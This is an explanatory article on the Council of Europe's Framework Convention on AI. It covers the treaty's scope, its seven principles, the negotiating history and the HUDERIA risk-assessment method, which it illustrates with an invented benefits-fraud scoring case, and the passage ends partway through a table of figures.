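# Kristian Bartholin on the principles, remedies and risk assessment in the Council of Europe's AI treaty

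## Bartholin's role and whom the treaty binds

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the Framework Convention) is a treaty in which states promise to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe is a Strasbourg organisation of 46 European states, separate from the European Union and best known for the European Court of Human Rights. Its Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) negotiated the treaty. The Committee of Ministers, in which the member governments sit, adopted the text on 17 May 2024, and states could sign it from 5 September (Council of Europe, 2024). According to the law journal eucrim, it is the first legally binding international instrument on AI, though it had not entered into force by late October 2026.

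Kristian Bartholin, a Danish lawyer, became Secretary of the CAI in 2022 and held the post when the committee finished the treaty. He had left the post by November 2025.

### The secretary and his public record

Bartholin worked in asylum law and criminal justice before he moved to AI. According to the OECD speaker biography *Kristian Bartholin*, he took a law degree in Copenhagen in 1996, worked for the Danish Immigration Service and two Danish ministries, and joined the European Commission as a seconded expert in 2003. His first post at the Council of Europe was with its anti-torture committee. From 2008 he worked in the Criminal Law Division as co-secretary of the European Committee on Crime Problems, and from 2012 to 2020 he was deputy head of the Counter-Terrorism Division. In 2022 he became head of the Digital Development Unit as well as Secretary of the CAI.

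A secretary of this kind is a civil servant. He and his staff (the Secretariat) prepare the meetings and papers and advise on the law, but only government delegates negotiate and vote. The Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2025) for the CAI's November 2025 meeting has nine pages of member states' delegates and five names for the Secretariat. Even the chair, Mario Hernández Ramos, a professor of constitutional law, is listed under Spain. Only the Committee of Ministers, which stood above the CAI, could adopt the draft. A secretary who drafts well may influence the wording a good deal, but nobody can infer Bartholin's own opinions from the treaty, because governments made its compromises.

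Albina Ovcearenco was the Secretary at that same meeting in November 2025. She also heads the Digital Development Unit, according to the Council of Europe's *Albina Ovcearenco*, so both of Bartholin's jobs have passed to her. The CAI's mandate ended with 2025, and a Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET) began work on 1 January 2026, as the Council of Europe announced in *New Committee Established*. In the Council of Europe list for CDNET's first meeting, in April 2026, Ovcearenco is again Secretary and Bartholin is not among the unit's staff.

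Bartholin's public record on the treaty appears to consist of two entries in a conference programme, *Kristian Bartholin*, with no transcript of either session. The panel of 13 June 2024 was about the AI norms then in preparation at the United Nations, the Council of Europe and the OECD. The panel of 15 May 2025 was about how police and national security agencies can use AI without undermining privacy, data protection and human rights. These entries are not enough to credit him with a view on the treaty's scope or its reach beyond Europe. The sources for what the treaty requires are its text and what governments have declared about it.

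### Why the duties fall on states

A framework convention is a treaty that fixes general principles and leaves the detail to national law and later agreements. The signatories note in the preamble that further instruments on specific questions may supplement the text. (The European Union's Official Journal published a Danish translation of the Council of Europe's treaty, *Europarådets rammekonvention om kunstig intelligens og menneskerettigheder, demokrati og retsstatsprincippet*, on 13 May 2026.) Most of the substantive articles require each Party to adopt or maintain measures to reach some result. A Party is a state, or the European Union, once the treaty binds it. Because a Party may maintain existing measures, a country whose law already achieves the result need not pass a new one. The measures may be legislative, administrative or of another kind, and under Article 1 a Party should grade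 them by the severity and probability of the harm.

Companies are not parties to the Framework Convention, so its duties reach them only when a Party puts those duties into its own law or uses other means to the same end. Once the treaty binds Norway, for example, Norway, rather than a software developer in Oslo, can breach it by failing to deal with the risks that the developer creates.

The Council of Europe treaty puts two general obligations first. Under Article 4, each Party must ensure that activities involving AI are consistent with its existing human rights obligations under international and domestic law. Under Article 5, each Party must take measures that seek to ensure that nobody uses AI systems to undermine democratic institutions and processes, including the separation of powers, the independence of the courts and access to justice. It must also protect public debate, so that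 people have fair access to it and can form opinions freely. Article 5 is worded less strictly than Article 4, since a Party must aim at the result but does not have to guarantee it. Neither article creates a new human right. The seven principles that follow them, and the provisions on remedies, build on existing rights.

### Deciding whether an activity is covered

Anyone applying the treaty has to begin by asking whether it applies at all, and that takes several steps.

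The treaty applies only where there is an AI system. Article 2 defines this as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce a result, for instance a decision, a prediction, a recommendation or a piece of content, which can affect a physical or virtual environment. The system's objectives may be explicit or implicit, and systems differ in how autonomous they are and how far they adapt once in use. Whether a system is covered depends mostly on whether it infers. A model that has learned from past cases which benefit claims look suspicious is clearly covered, and so is a chatbot, since it generates content. A formula that an official wrote out in full, and that a computer merely calculates, is probably not covered, however much it affects people.

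Article 3 also limits the treaty to activities that have the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. These activities can occur at any stage of an AI system's lifecycle, from design to retirement. Using a camera to pick out faulty screws on an assembly line would normally fall outside the treaty, but using the same technique on the workers might well be covered.

A Party must apply the treaty to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. A city that hires a contractor to score housing applications is therefore in the same position as one that scores them itself.

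The Council of Europe text is looser on all other private actors. Each Party must "address" the risks and impacts of their activities in a manner that conforms with the treaty's object and purpose, but it chooses how. It may apply Chapters II to VI to them, which cover general obligations, principles, remedies, risk assessment and implementation, or it may take "other appropriate measures". It declares its choice when signing or ratifying and may change it at any time. It may not use the choice to derogate from its international obligations to protect human rights. For members of the Council of Europe, these include the European Convention on Human Rights, under which the Strasbourg court has long required states to protect people against some abuses by private parties.

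Three signatories have made such declarations, which the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* reproduces. Norway will apply Chapters II to VI to private actors. The European Union will too, but "through the implementation of" its AI Act, the 2024 regulation on AI systems in the EU market, supported by other EU law. For companies in the EU, the relevant rules are therefore still those in the AI Act, and the treaty probably changes little. Ukraine has chosen other appropriate measures but does not specify them, so a Ukrainian company, or a person harmed by its system, cannot learn what to expect from the declaration alone. The remaining 18 signatories had declared nothing by late October 2026 and may wait until they ratify.

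### National security, defence and research

An activity that passes all these tests may still be exempt under Article 3, whose exemptions vary considerably in strength.

The treaty does not cover national defence. A Party also "is not required" to apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that these activities still comply with international law, including human rights obligations, and respect its democratic institutions and processes. That condition mostly restates duties the state already has, but the Party can set aside the treaty's own requirements to document what a system does, inform the people it affects, and assess risks before and during use. Article 3 does not define national security, so the government that wants to rely on the exemption is the first to judge what counts.

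The treaty does not exempt policing, so a police force that uses AI to decide whom to stop is covered like any other public authority. The hard cases will fall between policing and the exempt activities, especially in counter-terrorism, where the same system may serve both an ordinary criminal investigation and an intelligence operation.

The Council of Europe's AI treaty does not apply to research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing or similar activities have the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The exemption would therefore not cover a hospital that tries out an unfinished triage system on real patients, but it would probably cover a laboratory that runs the same system on invented cases. Even exempt research is subject to Article 13, which encourages Parties to allow supervised environments for testing, and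 to a duty in Article 25 to exchange useful information about AI.

### The argument over flexibility

One objection to the private-sector rule is that a person's protection depends on who uses the AI system. If a public employment service and a private recruiter use the same discriminatory model to rank the same candidates, a rejected candidate can rely on the full set of treaty standards against the public service (through national law), but against the recruiter only if the country has chosen to extend them. Since private firms build most AI systems and run many of them, the weaker obligation covers a large part of the AI people encounter. The national security exemption raises a similar worry, because it loosens the safeguards in a field where secrecy already makes abuse hard to detect.

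The Parliamentary Assembly, which brings together members of the national parliaments, considered the treaty while it was still a draft. In *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy*, Ævarsdóttir (2024) reported for the Assembly's Committee on Legal Affairs and Human Rights, which welcomed the finished draft and held strongly that legal regulation is necessary to avoid or mitigate the risks of AI. Anyone who agrees has reason to be uneasy about "other appropriate measures", which need not be law.

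The argument for the rule is that the treaty needed flexibility to achieve global reach. Countries regulate companies in very different ways, and a treaty that imposed one model would have suited Europe but lost the rest. Allison Peters came close to this position at the Internet Governance Forum, the United Nations' yearly conference on internet policy. In the session transcript, the IGF's *The 1st international treaty on AI and Human Rights* (2024), the moderator asked her how the text reflected the American approach and how it would promote human rights beyond Europe and the United States. She answered that a convention would help to set a "shared baseline".

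The signatures lend this some support. Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay have all signed, though none of them belongs to the Council of Europe. But none of the five has ratified, and American interest seems to have cooled. The United States sent apologies for the CAI's meeting of November 2025, and the Council of Europe recorded one American participant at CDNET's first meeting, an economic assistant from the observer's office in Strasbourg. If the non-European signatories never ratify, the governments will have made concessions for a wider reach that they did not get.

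The critics' case is also weaker on one point than it may look, because a Party may choose only the method. Whichever method it chooses, it must address the risks from private actors and report on how it does so. A state that did nothing about private companies would be in breach whatever its declaration said. But many responses fall between doing nothing and applying the treaty's standards in full, and the text gives little guidance on how much is enough.

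### Signatures, ratification and follow-up

By 23 October 2026, 20 states and the European Union had signed the treaty, most recently Albania in June, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Signing signals an intention, but a signatory must ratify to consent to be bound, and only the EU has done so. The European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Union ratified on 15 May 2026 at a session of the Committee of Ministers in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026).

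The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, according to eucrim. The EU has ratified it but is not a member state, so at least four more ratifications are needed, including three from members. No EU country has signed in its own name, and the 15 members that have signed include Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. If the EU countries continue to leave the treaty to the Union, the three ratifications from members will have to come from those 15 or from other non-EU members that have yet to sign. Until the threshold is met, the treaty strictly speaking has no Parties, and the EU has no obligations under it.

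Once the treaty is in force, a Conference of the Parties will oversee it, made up of the Parties' representatives under Article 23 of the Council of Europe text. The Conference can make recommendations on how to interpret and apply the treaty, consider amendments, examine the effects of the declarations on private actors, and help settle disputes amicably. The Secretary General of the Council of Europe convenes it when necessary, and must do so if a majority of the Parties or the Committee of Ministers asks. Its listed tasks do not include fining a Party or hearing a complaint from an individual.

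The Conference's main source of information will be the Parties. Under Article 24, each must report to the Conference within two years of becoming a Party, and periodically after that, on what it has done about public authorities and private actors. The Conference decides the format of these reports and must agree on its rules of procedure by consensus within twelve months of the treaty's entry into force. For the time being, CDNET acts as custodian of the treaty, according to the Council of Europe's *Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET)*. It promotes the text and is developing HUDERIA, the non-binding method for assessing AI systems that the CAI adopted alongside the treaty. Governments can use the method now, without waiting for ratifications.

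## What the seven principles require

Articles 7 to 13 of the Framework Convention contain seven principles: human dignity and individual autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability and responsibility, equality and non-discrimination, privacy and data protection, reliability, and safe innovation. Under Article 6, each Party must implement them in a way that suits its own legal system, so Parties may meet the same principle with quite different laws. Most of these articles are one sentence long. The main guide to them is the Explanatory Report, the official commentary that the Council of Europe (2024) published with the treaty. It is not an authoritative interpretation, but it gives many examples of suitable measures.

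Bartholin does not appear to have commented publicly on any of the seven principles. The closest source from the Secretariat is a set of slides by his colleague Louise Riondel, Co-Secretary of the CAI, titled *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Riondel (2024) lists the principles and calls the treaty "essentially technology neutral", but does not explain what each principle requires. No court has applied the articles, since the treaty is not yet in force, so any example of compliance or failure is only an illustration.

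### Dignity, transparency and accountability

Under Article 7, a Party must adopt or maintain measures to respect human dignity and individual autonomy in activities involving AI. Autonomy means people can make their own choices without coercion. According to the Explanatory Report, the use of AI should not reduce people to "mere data points", and nobody should present a machine as human in a way that interferes with dignity. The drafters included autonomy because AI systems can imitate and manipulate. A Party could meet the article with a law against manipulative systems, such as a chatbot a benefits office designs to wear claimants down until they drop an appeal. One sign of failure would be a welfare office that stops payments because of a score, without requiring an official to consider the person's circumstances.

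Article 8 requires each Party to have "adequate" transparency and oversight requirements, tailored to the context and the risk, including requirements for identifying AI-generated content. The drafters understood transparency to include explainability, the capacity to give understandable reasons for a system's output, and interpretability, the ability to understand how the system works internally. They accepted that even a system's developers often cannot trace exactly how it reached a result, so a Party's obligations depend partly on the state of the art. Parties must also weigh openness against privacy, trade secrets and national security. Oversight can involve audits, human supervision or a specialised authority, and the Explanatory Report also suggests protecting whistleblowers.

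If an immigration service uses AI to sort visa applications, for instance, the Party could require the service to publish the system's purpose, its known limitations and the factors it considers. If the service could not list those factors even for its own supervisors, the Party would probably not be meeting the requirement. For generated content, the usual measures are labels and watermarks (recognisable signatures embedded in the output), as far as these techniques work.

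Article 9 requires a Party to ensure accountability and responsibility when AI harms human rights, democracy or the rule of law. People must be able to trace what happened to a person or organisation that is answerable for it. Existing rules on civil or criminal liability may be enough if they work for AI. A Party could also require every public body to name the official responsible for a system before anyone uses it, and to set out in the contract what the supplier is responsible for. The sign of failure, familiar from other technologies, is that after a wrongful decision the agency blames the supplier, the supplier blames the agency's data, and the law offers no way to decide between them. The drafters also understood Article 9 to include making those responsible consider risks in advance, which Article 16 develops.

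### Equality, privacy and reliability

The first paragraph of Article 10 requires each Party to adopt or maintain measures "with a view to ensuring" that AI activities respect equality and the existing prohibition of discrimination. In the second, each Party undertakes to adopt or maintain measures aimed at overcoming inequalities, so as to achieve fair outcomes. The second paragraph matters because a system can apply the same rule to everyone and still reproduce an old disadvantage. For example, a hiring model trained on the careers of past employees may mark down women who took time off to raise children, even if it has no data on applicants' sex.

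The Explanatory Report traces bias to causes including developers' stereotypes, unrepresentative training data, the setting in which a system is used, and people's tendency to trust a machine over their own judgement. A Party could require public bodies to compare a system's error rates between groups, before and during use. The drafters also wanted the people affected to have a say where appropriate, and those people could help decide which groups to compare.

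The Dutch childcare benefits scandal predates the treaty, but a similar case today would be strong evidence that a Party had not met Article 10. In the Council of Europe's *Summary of the exchange of views with external independent experts* (2024), the legal scholar Alberto Quintavalla describes how the tax authorities looked for benefits fraud with algorithms that disproportionately flagged non-Dutch nationals. Miriam Kullmann, a professor of labour law, told the same meeting that the algorithms selected people by profiles such as dual nationality, which led to wrongful penalties.

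Under Article 11, a Party must ensure protection for people's privacy rights and personal data, with effective safeguards for individuals. The negotiating states have different privacy traditions, and the drafters did not endorse any one model. They mentioned the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and Convention 108+, the modernised version of the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection treaty, as examples. Most of the negotiating states already had a data protection or privacy law, so many Parties will rely on the word "maintain" here. But an older law may not fit AI well. A Party could usefully give its data protection authority clear powers over the data used to train a model and over what the model infers about people. A Party would have failed to meet Article 11 if a ministry could train a fraud detector on medical records that patients had supplied for treatment, and neither the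 law nor a supervisor set any limits.

Article 12 requires each Party to take, "as appropriate", measures to promote the reliability of AI systems and trust in their outputs. This covers accuracy, robustness, data quality and cybersecurity. The Explanatory Report emphasizes technical standards, and audits or certification to check whether developers follow them. A Party could require an independent accuracy test before a hospital uses a diagnostic system, and another after each major update. It would be a bad sign if hospitals kept using a system after its errors became known and no authority could order a new test.

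One drawback of relying on standards is that private or unrepresentative bodies often write them, as Vladislava Stoyanova, a legal scholar at Lund University, argues in her article on the treaty, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The drafters were aware of the problem and called for a transparent and inclusive process that is consistent with human rights.

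### Safe innovation and controlled testing

Under Article 13, each Party "is called upon to enable, as appropriate," controlled environments in which developers can build and test AI systems under the authorities' supervision. The best-known kind is the regulatory sandbox. Typically, a developer brings an unfinished system to a regulator, and the two agree on the trial's purpose, limits and length. The developer corrects faults before release, and the regulator follows the trial and learns where existing rules are unclear or do not suit the technology.

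A city might want AI to help emergency operators decide which calls are most urgent. In a sandbox, the city could first run the system on recorded calls, and then alongside operators who still made every decision. The health and data protection authorities would see the errors before the system could delay an ambulance. The Explanatory Report also mentions lighter arrangements, such as special guidance and no-action letters, in which a regulator explains when it does not intend to take enforcement action.

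The other principles protect people, but the list also includes innovation, partly because the Committee of Ministers had told the CAI to write a treaty "conducive to innovation". The drafters also argued that a lack of regulation can hold back innovation as much as regulation can. Some developers, including those with a public-interest mission, will not go ahead unless they can be reasonably sure that a system is safe. If they have nowhere to find out, more reckless competitors go ahead without them. New systems also build on older ones, so insecure products hold back later work. And developers can deal with some risks effectively only at the design stage.

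There is also a more political explanation. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a study based partly on interviews about the negotiations, lists sandboxes among the ideas that the European Commission brought into the treaty from the EU's AI Act. Both explanations could be true, since the Commission could have promoted a familiar idea that other delegations also found useful.

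Article 13 aims to foster innovation "while avoiding adverse impacts", so it does not give innovation priority over rights. A sandbox that suspended the ban on discrimination would conflict with that aim. If a country's developers cannot test a system with a regulator until after release, the country has plainly not implemented the article. It would probably not be in breach, though, because the article only calls on countries to act.

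### How the verbs change the duties

The treaty's wording varies both in how firmly a Party must act and in what its measures must achieve.

| Article | How firmly the Party must act | What the measures are for |
|---|---|---|
| 7, dignity and autonomy | "shall adopt or maintain" | to respect both |
| 8, transparency and oversight | "shall adopt or maintain" | to ensure adequate requirements |
| 9, accountability and responsibility | "shall adopt or maintain" | to ensure both |
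| 10(1), non-discrimination | "shall adopt or maintain" | "with a view to ensuring" respect for equality |
| 10(2), inequalities | "undertakes to adopt or maintain" | "aimed at overcoming" them |
| 11, privacy and data | "shall adopt or maintain" | to ensure protection and safeguards |
| 12, reliability | "shall take, as appropriate" | to promote reliability and trust |
| 13, safe innovation | "is called upon to enable, as appropriate" | to foster innovation while avoiding harm |

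"Shall" creates a legal duty, and "adopt or maintain" does not weaken it much. According to the Explanatory Report, a Party should assess the risks and decide whether its existing measures are good enough before relying on them. These measures can include official guidance, court decisions and agreements with industry, so a Party can sometimes meet a legal duty by fairly soft means.

"To ensure" ties the measures to a result. A Party that passed an accountability law too complicated for anyone to use would have adopted a measure without ensuring accountability. But the phrase does not make a Party responsible for every harm. Stoyanova makes this point about Article 4, the general duty to protect human rights, which contains the same phrase. Under human rights law, whether a state is in breach also depends on whether it knew or should have known about the risk, and whether it could reasonably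 have done more. "With a view to ensuring", in Article 10, is looser still, because it describes the purpose of the measures. A Party might comply with that paragraph even if some discrimination persists, but the existing prohibition of discrimination would still bind it.

Article 12 keeps the word "shall", so a Party may not ignore reliability altogether, but almost everything else in the article weakens the duty. The Party decides what is appropriate and only has to promote reliability. Its measures "could include" requirements on quality and security, but they don't have to. To show a breach, one would probably have to prove that a government did nothing at all or disregarded serious, known failures.

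Stoyanova reads the article more strictly, in a way that is hard to reconcile with its text. She describes an obligation to ensure adequate quality and security, and concludes that there must be a way to question a system even when it officially meets a standard. That would be good policy, but the article uses "promote" where she uses "ensuring". The drafters did suggest giving people reliable information about whether developers follow the rules in practice, but wrote only that measures "may" include this.

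Article 13, on safe innovation, is weaker still. It invites governments to build sandboxes, and they are probably expected only to consider the idea seriously. Article 6 requires each Party to implement all the principles, including this one, but it can hardly create a duty to build sandboxes, because Article 13 is the more specific provision. A government that does set up a sandbox must still avoid adverse impacts, and firmer duties elsewhere in the treaty may apply to the trial.

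The negotiators seem to have chosen these verbs with care. Stoyanova records that in the July 2023 draft, the paragraph on inequalities only "called upon" Parties to adopt special measures. In Article 10 of the final text, each Party "undertakes" to adopt or maintain them, but Article 13 uses the weaker "called upon".

### What the negotiators removed

The change to Article 10 was an exception to an overall fall in protection, which Stoyanova found by comparing the published drafts, from the "Zero Draft" of June 2022 to the text that the CAI finished in March 2024. The early drafts gave "AI subjects", meaning people affected by a system, the right to see the relevant records, have a human review a decision, and know that they were dealing with AI. These drafts also required public bodies to have a legal basis for using AI and to consider beforehand whether the use was necessary and proportionate.

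The February 2023 draft narrowed the rule for public bodies to systems that "substantially" informed their decisions. By July 2023 both that rule and the rights were gone. The negotiators had also planned to sort systems by risk level and ban some, but they dropped this plan early.

The drafts support her conclusion on all these points. They do not show who asked for the changes or why, since the drafting group met in confidence and the governments' positions remain unpublished. Not every principle became weaker. The wording on transparency hardly changed until December 2023, when the negotiators added a reference to identifying AI-generated content. The provisions on data protection seem to have been uncontroversial throughout.

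Other European institutions were worried during the talks. The Council of Europe's own Commissioner for Human Rights asked for "unambiguous obligations" in a Council of Europe statement in the final stage. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, feared in March 2024 that the draft might not be strong and effective, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published EDPS Statement regarding Plenary Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence*.

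### Abstract principles or detailed rules

The drafters defended general wording as a way to make the treaty last. According to the Explanatory Report, they wrote the principles "at a high level of generality" so that governments could apply them flexibly as circumstances changed. Thomas Schneider, who chaired the CAI from 2022 to 2024, argued for a "high-level, future-proof framework" in the Council of Europe exchange with outside experts. In a Council of Europe brochure, Secretary General Alain Berset also argues that the law has to protect people "whatever the technology".

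The text supports them to the extent that none of the seven articles depends on a particular technique. A new kind of model might soon date a rule written for today's chatbots, but it would not make the duty of accountability obsolete. That the treaty will last is still a prediction. Hoxtell thinks its flexibility should help, and compares the treaty with the Council of Europe's Cybercrime Convention, which is still in use more than two decades after its adoption. But he also expects that flexibility to produce uneven results across countries, which would make the treaty less effective.

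The wish for a lasting treaty may explain why the drafters avoided technical rules, but it does not explain why they took out individual rights, because a rule can be neutral between technologies and still be detailed. The right to have a human review a decision, which the negotiators deleted, mentions no technology and would apply to a simple statistical model as well as to the most advanced system. The Cybercrime Convention is itself fairly specific, since it defines offences such as illegal access to a computer system.

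Jasper Finke, who led the German delegation, gave a more practical explanation for the principles' generality. Speaking in a personal capacity at a European internet governance conference, he recalled that the negotiators had about a year and a half. Specific rules take longer to agree, he said, so negotiators who are short of time have to start from abstract principles. The transcript, EuroDIG's *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2025), is machine-made, but his point is clear enough. He added that a global treaty has to accommodate more interests, and that national legislators and the CAI would have to make the principles more specific afterwards. Hoxtell likewise found that the Commission and many EU governments preferred wide participation to an ambitious text. The principles are therefore general partly by design and partly because the negotiators had to finish quickly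 with many countries on board.

Stoyanova does not conclude from the lost protections that the remaining duties are weak. She points to the EU's AI Act, which reserves many of its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. A system used in a listed field such as asylum can escape that category if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Whether the strict requirements apply then depends largely on how officials interpret a vague exception. The treaty's principles have no high-risk category, so nobody can avoid them by classifying a system differently.

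She is right about coverage, but a duty that applies to every system may still require little of each. An asylum office that has to be "adequately" transparent can argue that a short notice on its website is adequate, while the AI Act sets much more detailed requirements for the systems it classifies as high-risk. Her claim is most convincing for Articles 8, 9 and 11, where a Party must ensure a result, and least convincing for Articles 12 and 13.

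Stoyanova also expects the principles to help the courts. Existing human rights were not written with AI in mind, and judges will have to work out what they require. Dignity and autonomy, for example, could support a right to refuse an AI-generated decision in some situations. The treaty allows for this but does not require it. Since the treaty creates no new human rights, a court would have to find the right to refuse within an existing one, such as the right to private life.

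The drafters felt able to keep the principles general partly because every Party already has a detailed body of human rights law. Stoyanova doubts that this law is specific enough, since it is still adapting to AI. If she is right, the treaty relies for its detail on a body of law that needs the treaty's own principles to develop.

The Council of Europe's Steering Committee for Human Rights has since tried to narrow the gap with a handbook on human rights and AI, dated April 2026. The handbook is meant to complement the treaty and draws on the European Convention on Human Rights and the European Social Charter, according to the French edition, *Manuel sur les droits humains et l’intelligence artificielle*. The English version covers human dignity and the "living instrument" doctrine, under which the Strasbourg court interprets the European Convention in the light of present-day conditions.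 Judges and ministries can use the handbook as guidance, but binding detail will have to come from legislation, further treaties or judgments.

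## How to assess a system's risks and impacts

An official deciding whether a particular AI system should go ahead needs more than general principles, so Article 16 of the Framework Convention requires each Party to have a way of managing risks. The CAI also wrote HUDERIA, a voluntary method that guides an assessment team through the work. Bartholin does not appear to have spoken publicly about either. Louise Riondel and Vadim Pak, a legal and policy adviser to the CAI, have explained them for the Secretariat.

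### What Article 16 requires

Each Party must adopt or maintain measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI systems to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, taking the seven principles into account. According to the Council of Europe's treaty text, the effort should depend on a system's context and intended use, and on the severity and probability of harm, which Article 1 also mentions. For example, a library's tool for recommending novels needs far less attention than a court's tool for advising on bail.

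The measures must also apply repeatedly during the system's lifecycle and include monitoring and written records. Where appropriate, they must consider the views of people whose rights may be affected and require tests before first use and after significant changes.

Article 16 also requires each Party to assess the need for a moratorium, a ban or another appropriate measure for uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each Party decides which uses are incompatible, so a government that finds none never has to consider a ban. If it does find one, it may choose a milder measure. The Explanatory Report advises Parties to keep bans and moratoria for unacceptable risks and to review them, so that they can lift a ban once the risk has fallen enough.

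### Who has to carry out the assessment

Article 16 addresses "each Party", and the treaty alone does not require companies to assess anything. Its wording does not support Riondel's summary, in slides from July 2024, of this part of the treaty as an "obligation for relevant AI actors" to carry out risk and impact assessments. Under the Explanatory Report, a Party may sort systems into risk categories by regulation, assign assessments to the organisations that build or use the systems, or do both. It may also limit those assessments to certain kinds of system and adjust the paperwork to what different companies can manage.

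Riondel's summary still fairly describes what usually has to happen. Someone has to examine the individual system, and a ministry can rarely do that without the people who built it or use it. The summary is also more accurate for public bodies, to which every Party must apply the treaty.

### HUDERIA and an invented case

In *Introducing the HUDERIA*, Pak traces the method to January 2023, when the CAI decided on three tiers: the binding duty in Article 16, a non-binding methodology, and a practical model to help people apply it. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, prepared the original proposal. Pak's slides, from July 2024, describe a draft that the CAI changed before adopting the methodology on 28 November.

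The final version, the Council of Europe's *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), has four elements: a context-based risk analysis (COBRA), stakeholder engagement, a risk and impact assessment, and a mitigation plan. The team then reviews its work throughout the system's life. Users may change the order or leave parts out.

HUDERIA has no legal effect, so a completed assessment does not prove that a Party has met Article 16. The Council of Europe has described HUDERIA's relationship to the treaty inconsistently. Its *AI Risk and Impact Assessment* (2025), a training announcement, states that HUDERIA "supports the implementation" of the treaty. But a Council of Europe text for the Ministers' Deputies, who represent the member governments, describes it as "not a means to implement the Framework Convention".

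In this invented example, a national benefits agency pays income support to 100,000 people and wants a model to give each of them a fraud score once a year. It plans to stop payments to anyone with a high score until that person proves their entitlement, which takes about six weeks. In a trial on last year's claims, which does not affect payments, the model flags 4,000 people. Caseworkers check every flag and find that 1,000 of these people committed fraud and 3,000 did nothing wrong.

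### COBRA

The team uses COBRA to decide how much further assessment a system needs, and whether to build it at all. The team should include technical and non-technical members, such as data scientists, human rights lawyers and people who know the service. They start from the business case and other project documents, and describe the system's purpose, its data, the people it may affect and the role humans play in its decisions.

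They then look for risk factors, which are conditions that make harm more likely without necessarily causing it. Some come from the field where the agency will use the system, including any history of discrimination there. Others come from the system's design and data, or from how staff will use its results.

Next, the team lists the possible harms and makes a first estimate of each, using four variables:

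- **Scale** is how serious the harm is.
- **Scope** is how many people it affects and for how long, with attention to vulnerable groups.
- **Reversibility** is how far people can return to their previous situation or an equivalent one.
- **Probability** is how likely the harm is.

Severity consists of scale, scope and reversibility. HUDERIA prescribes no score or formula for combining the variables. Pak's slides on the draft included a "risk calibration mechanism" for this purpose, but the adopted text only invites users to consider one. They may use numbers, a risk matrix or a reasoned judgement.

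COBRA ends with triage. The team can stop there if harm is unlikely or insignificant, or if the agency abandons the system as incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. To help with this decision, HUDERIA lists "zero questions", such as whether AI suits the problem, whether existing methods would do better, and whether the agency has the staff and money to control the risks.

The benefits agency's team can already see a serious problem, because the model wrongly flags three people for every fraud it catches, and each of them would lose six weeks' income. Suppose also that an ordinary comparison with tax records finds 700 of the 1,000 frauds with hardly any false flags, so that the model finds only 300 more. The team could reasonably stop here, but the managers want to know whether a better version is possible, so the assessment continues.

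COBRA can fail when the people who want a system also decide how much risk is acceptable. If this team had noted only that the model flags 4% of claimants and that staff can correct mistakes, it could have called the risk low and skipped the rest of the assessment.

### Stakeholder engagement

The team now asks people outside it about the likely harms. This element is optional, and how much they participate depends on the risks found in COBRA and on limits such as time and money. The team starts from COBRA's list of affected groups and pays particular attention to people who face disproportionate risk, are especially vulnerable or have little influence over the system.

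Its members also consider how their own backgrounds might limit what they notice, which HUDERIA calls "positionality reflection". They set objectives, choose suitable methods and hold the consultations. The result should be a documented account of how the system might harm people and what could prevent it.

The agency's team meets claimants, a tenants' association, a migrants' group and its own caseworkers. It learns that many immigrants do shift work with irregular pay and report their income late because their payslips arrive late. The model has learned to treat late reporting as a sign of fraud. Claimants also explain that they can lose their homes if they go six weeks without money.

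Consultation can come too late or reach the wrong people. If the agency had waited to consult people until after signing a contract, it might have been unable to change the model. An online survey could have missed the people with the most to lose. Participants also need enough information about the system to understand how it might affect them.

### The risk and impact assessment

For systems that pose significant risks, the team then works out how each harm could happen and estimates the four variables in more detail. It draws on COBRA and any consultations, and uses the results to decide which harms need action first.

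An average can understate the risk to a particular group. HUDERIA therefore includes the "level of exposure", the proportion of a group that a system harms, and gives the example of poorer people affected by a model that allocates public benefits. In the agency's case, 20,000 claimants are immigrants and 80,000 are not. Each group received 1,500 false flags, so the level of exposure is 7.5% among immigrants and 1.9% among the rest, compared with 3% overall.

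The team judges the scale to be grave, because claimants need the money for food and rent. The scope is 3,000 people a year and their families, and immigrants are four times as exposed as others. The harm is only partly reversible, since the agency can repay the money but cannot always undo an eviction. Based on the trial, further false flags are almost certain, though far fewer people will lose their homes than miss a rent payment. The team does not have to combine these findings into a single score, which might make the evictions harder to see among the many smaller losses.

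The assessment should also consider cumulative effects. If the housing office receives the same fraud flag, a person could lose both their income and their place on a waiting list because of one error. A team that examined only the model would miss this. The hardest choice is often how to rank a rare but grave harm against a common but mild one, and two careful teams could reach different answers.

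### The mitigation plan

The team and the agency's managers turn these findings into a plan. HUDERIA ranks the possible measures from most to least preferred: avoiding the harm, reducing it, restoring people to their previous situation and, only when nothing else works, compensating them. Existing law limits these choices, so an agency may not simply pay compensation for discrimination that it has a duty to prevent. The finished plan should set out the measures, who is responsible for each, how the agency will monitor them and, where appropriate, which remedies are open to the people affected.

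To avoid the worst harm, the benefits agency decides never to stop payments because of a score alone. A caseworker must first investigate each flag while the payments continue. To reduce false flags, the developers remove late reporting from the model's inputs and retrain it. If the agency still cuts someone's income wrongly, it will repay the money, cover any late-rent charges, and compensate the person for losses it cannot undo. The agency then repeats the trial.

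| Invented figures for one year | First model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants scored | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flags | 4,000 | 2,400 |
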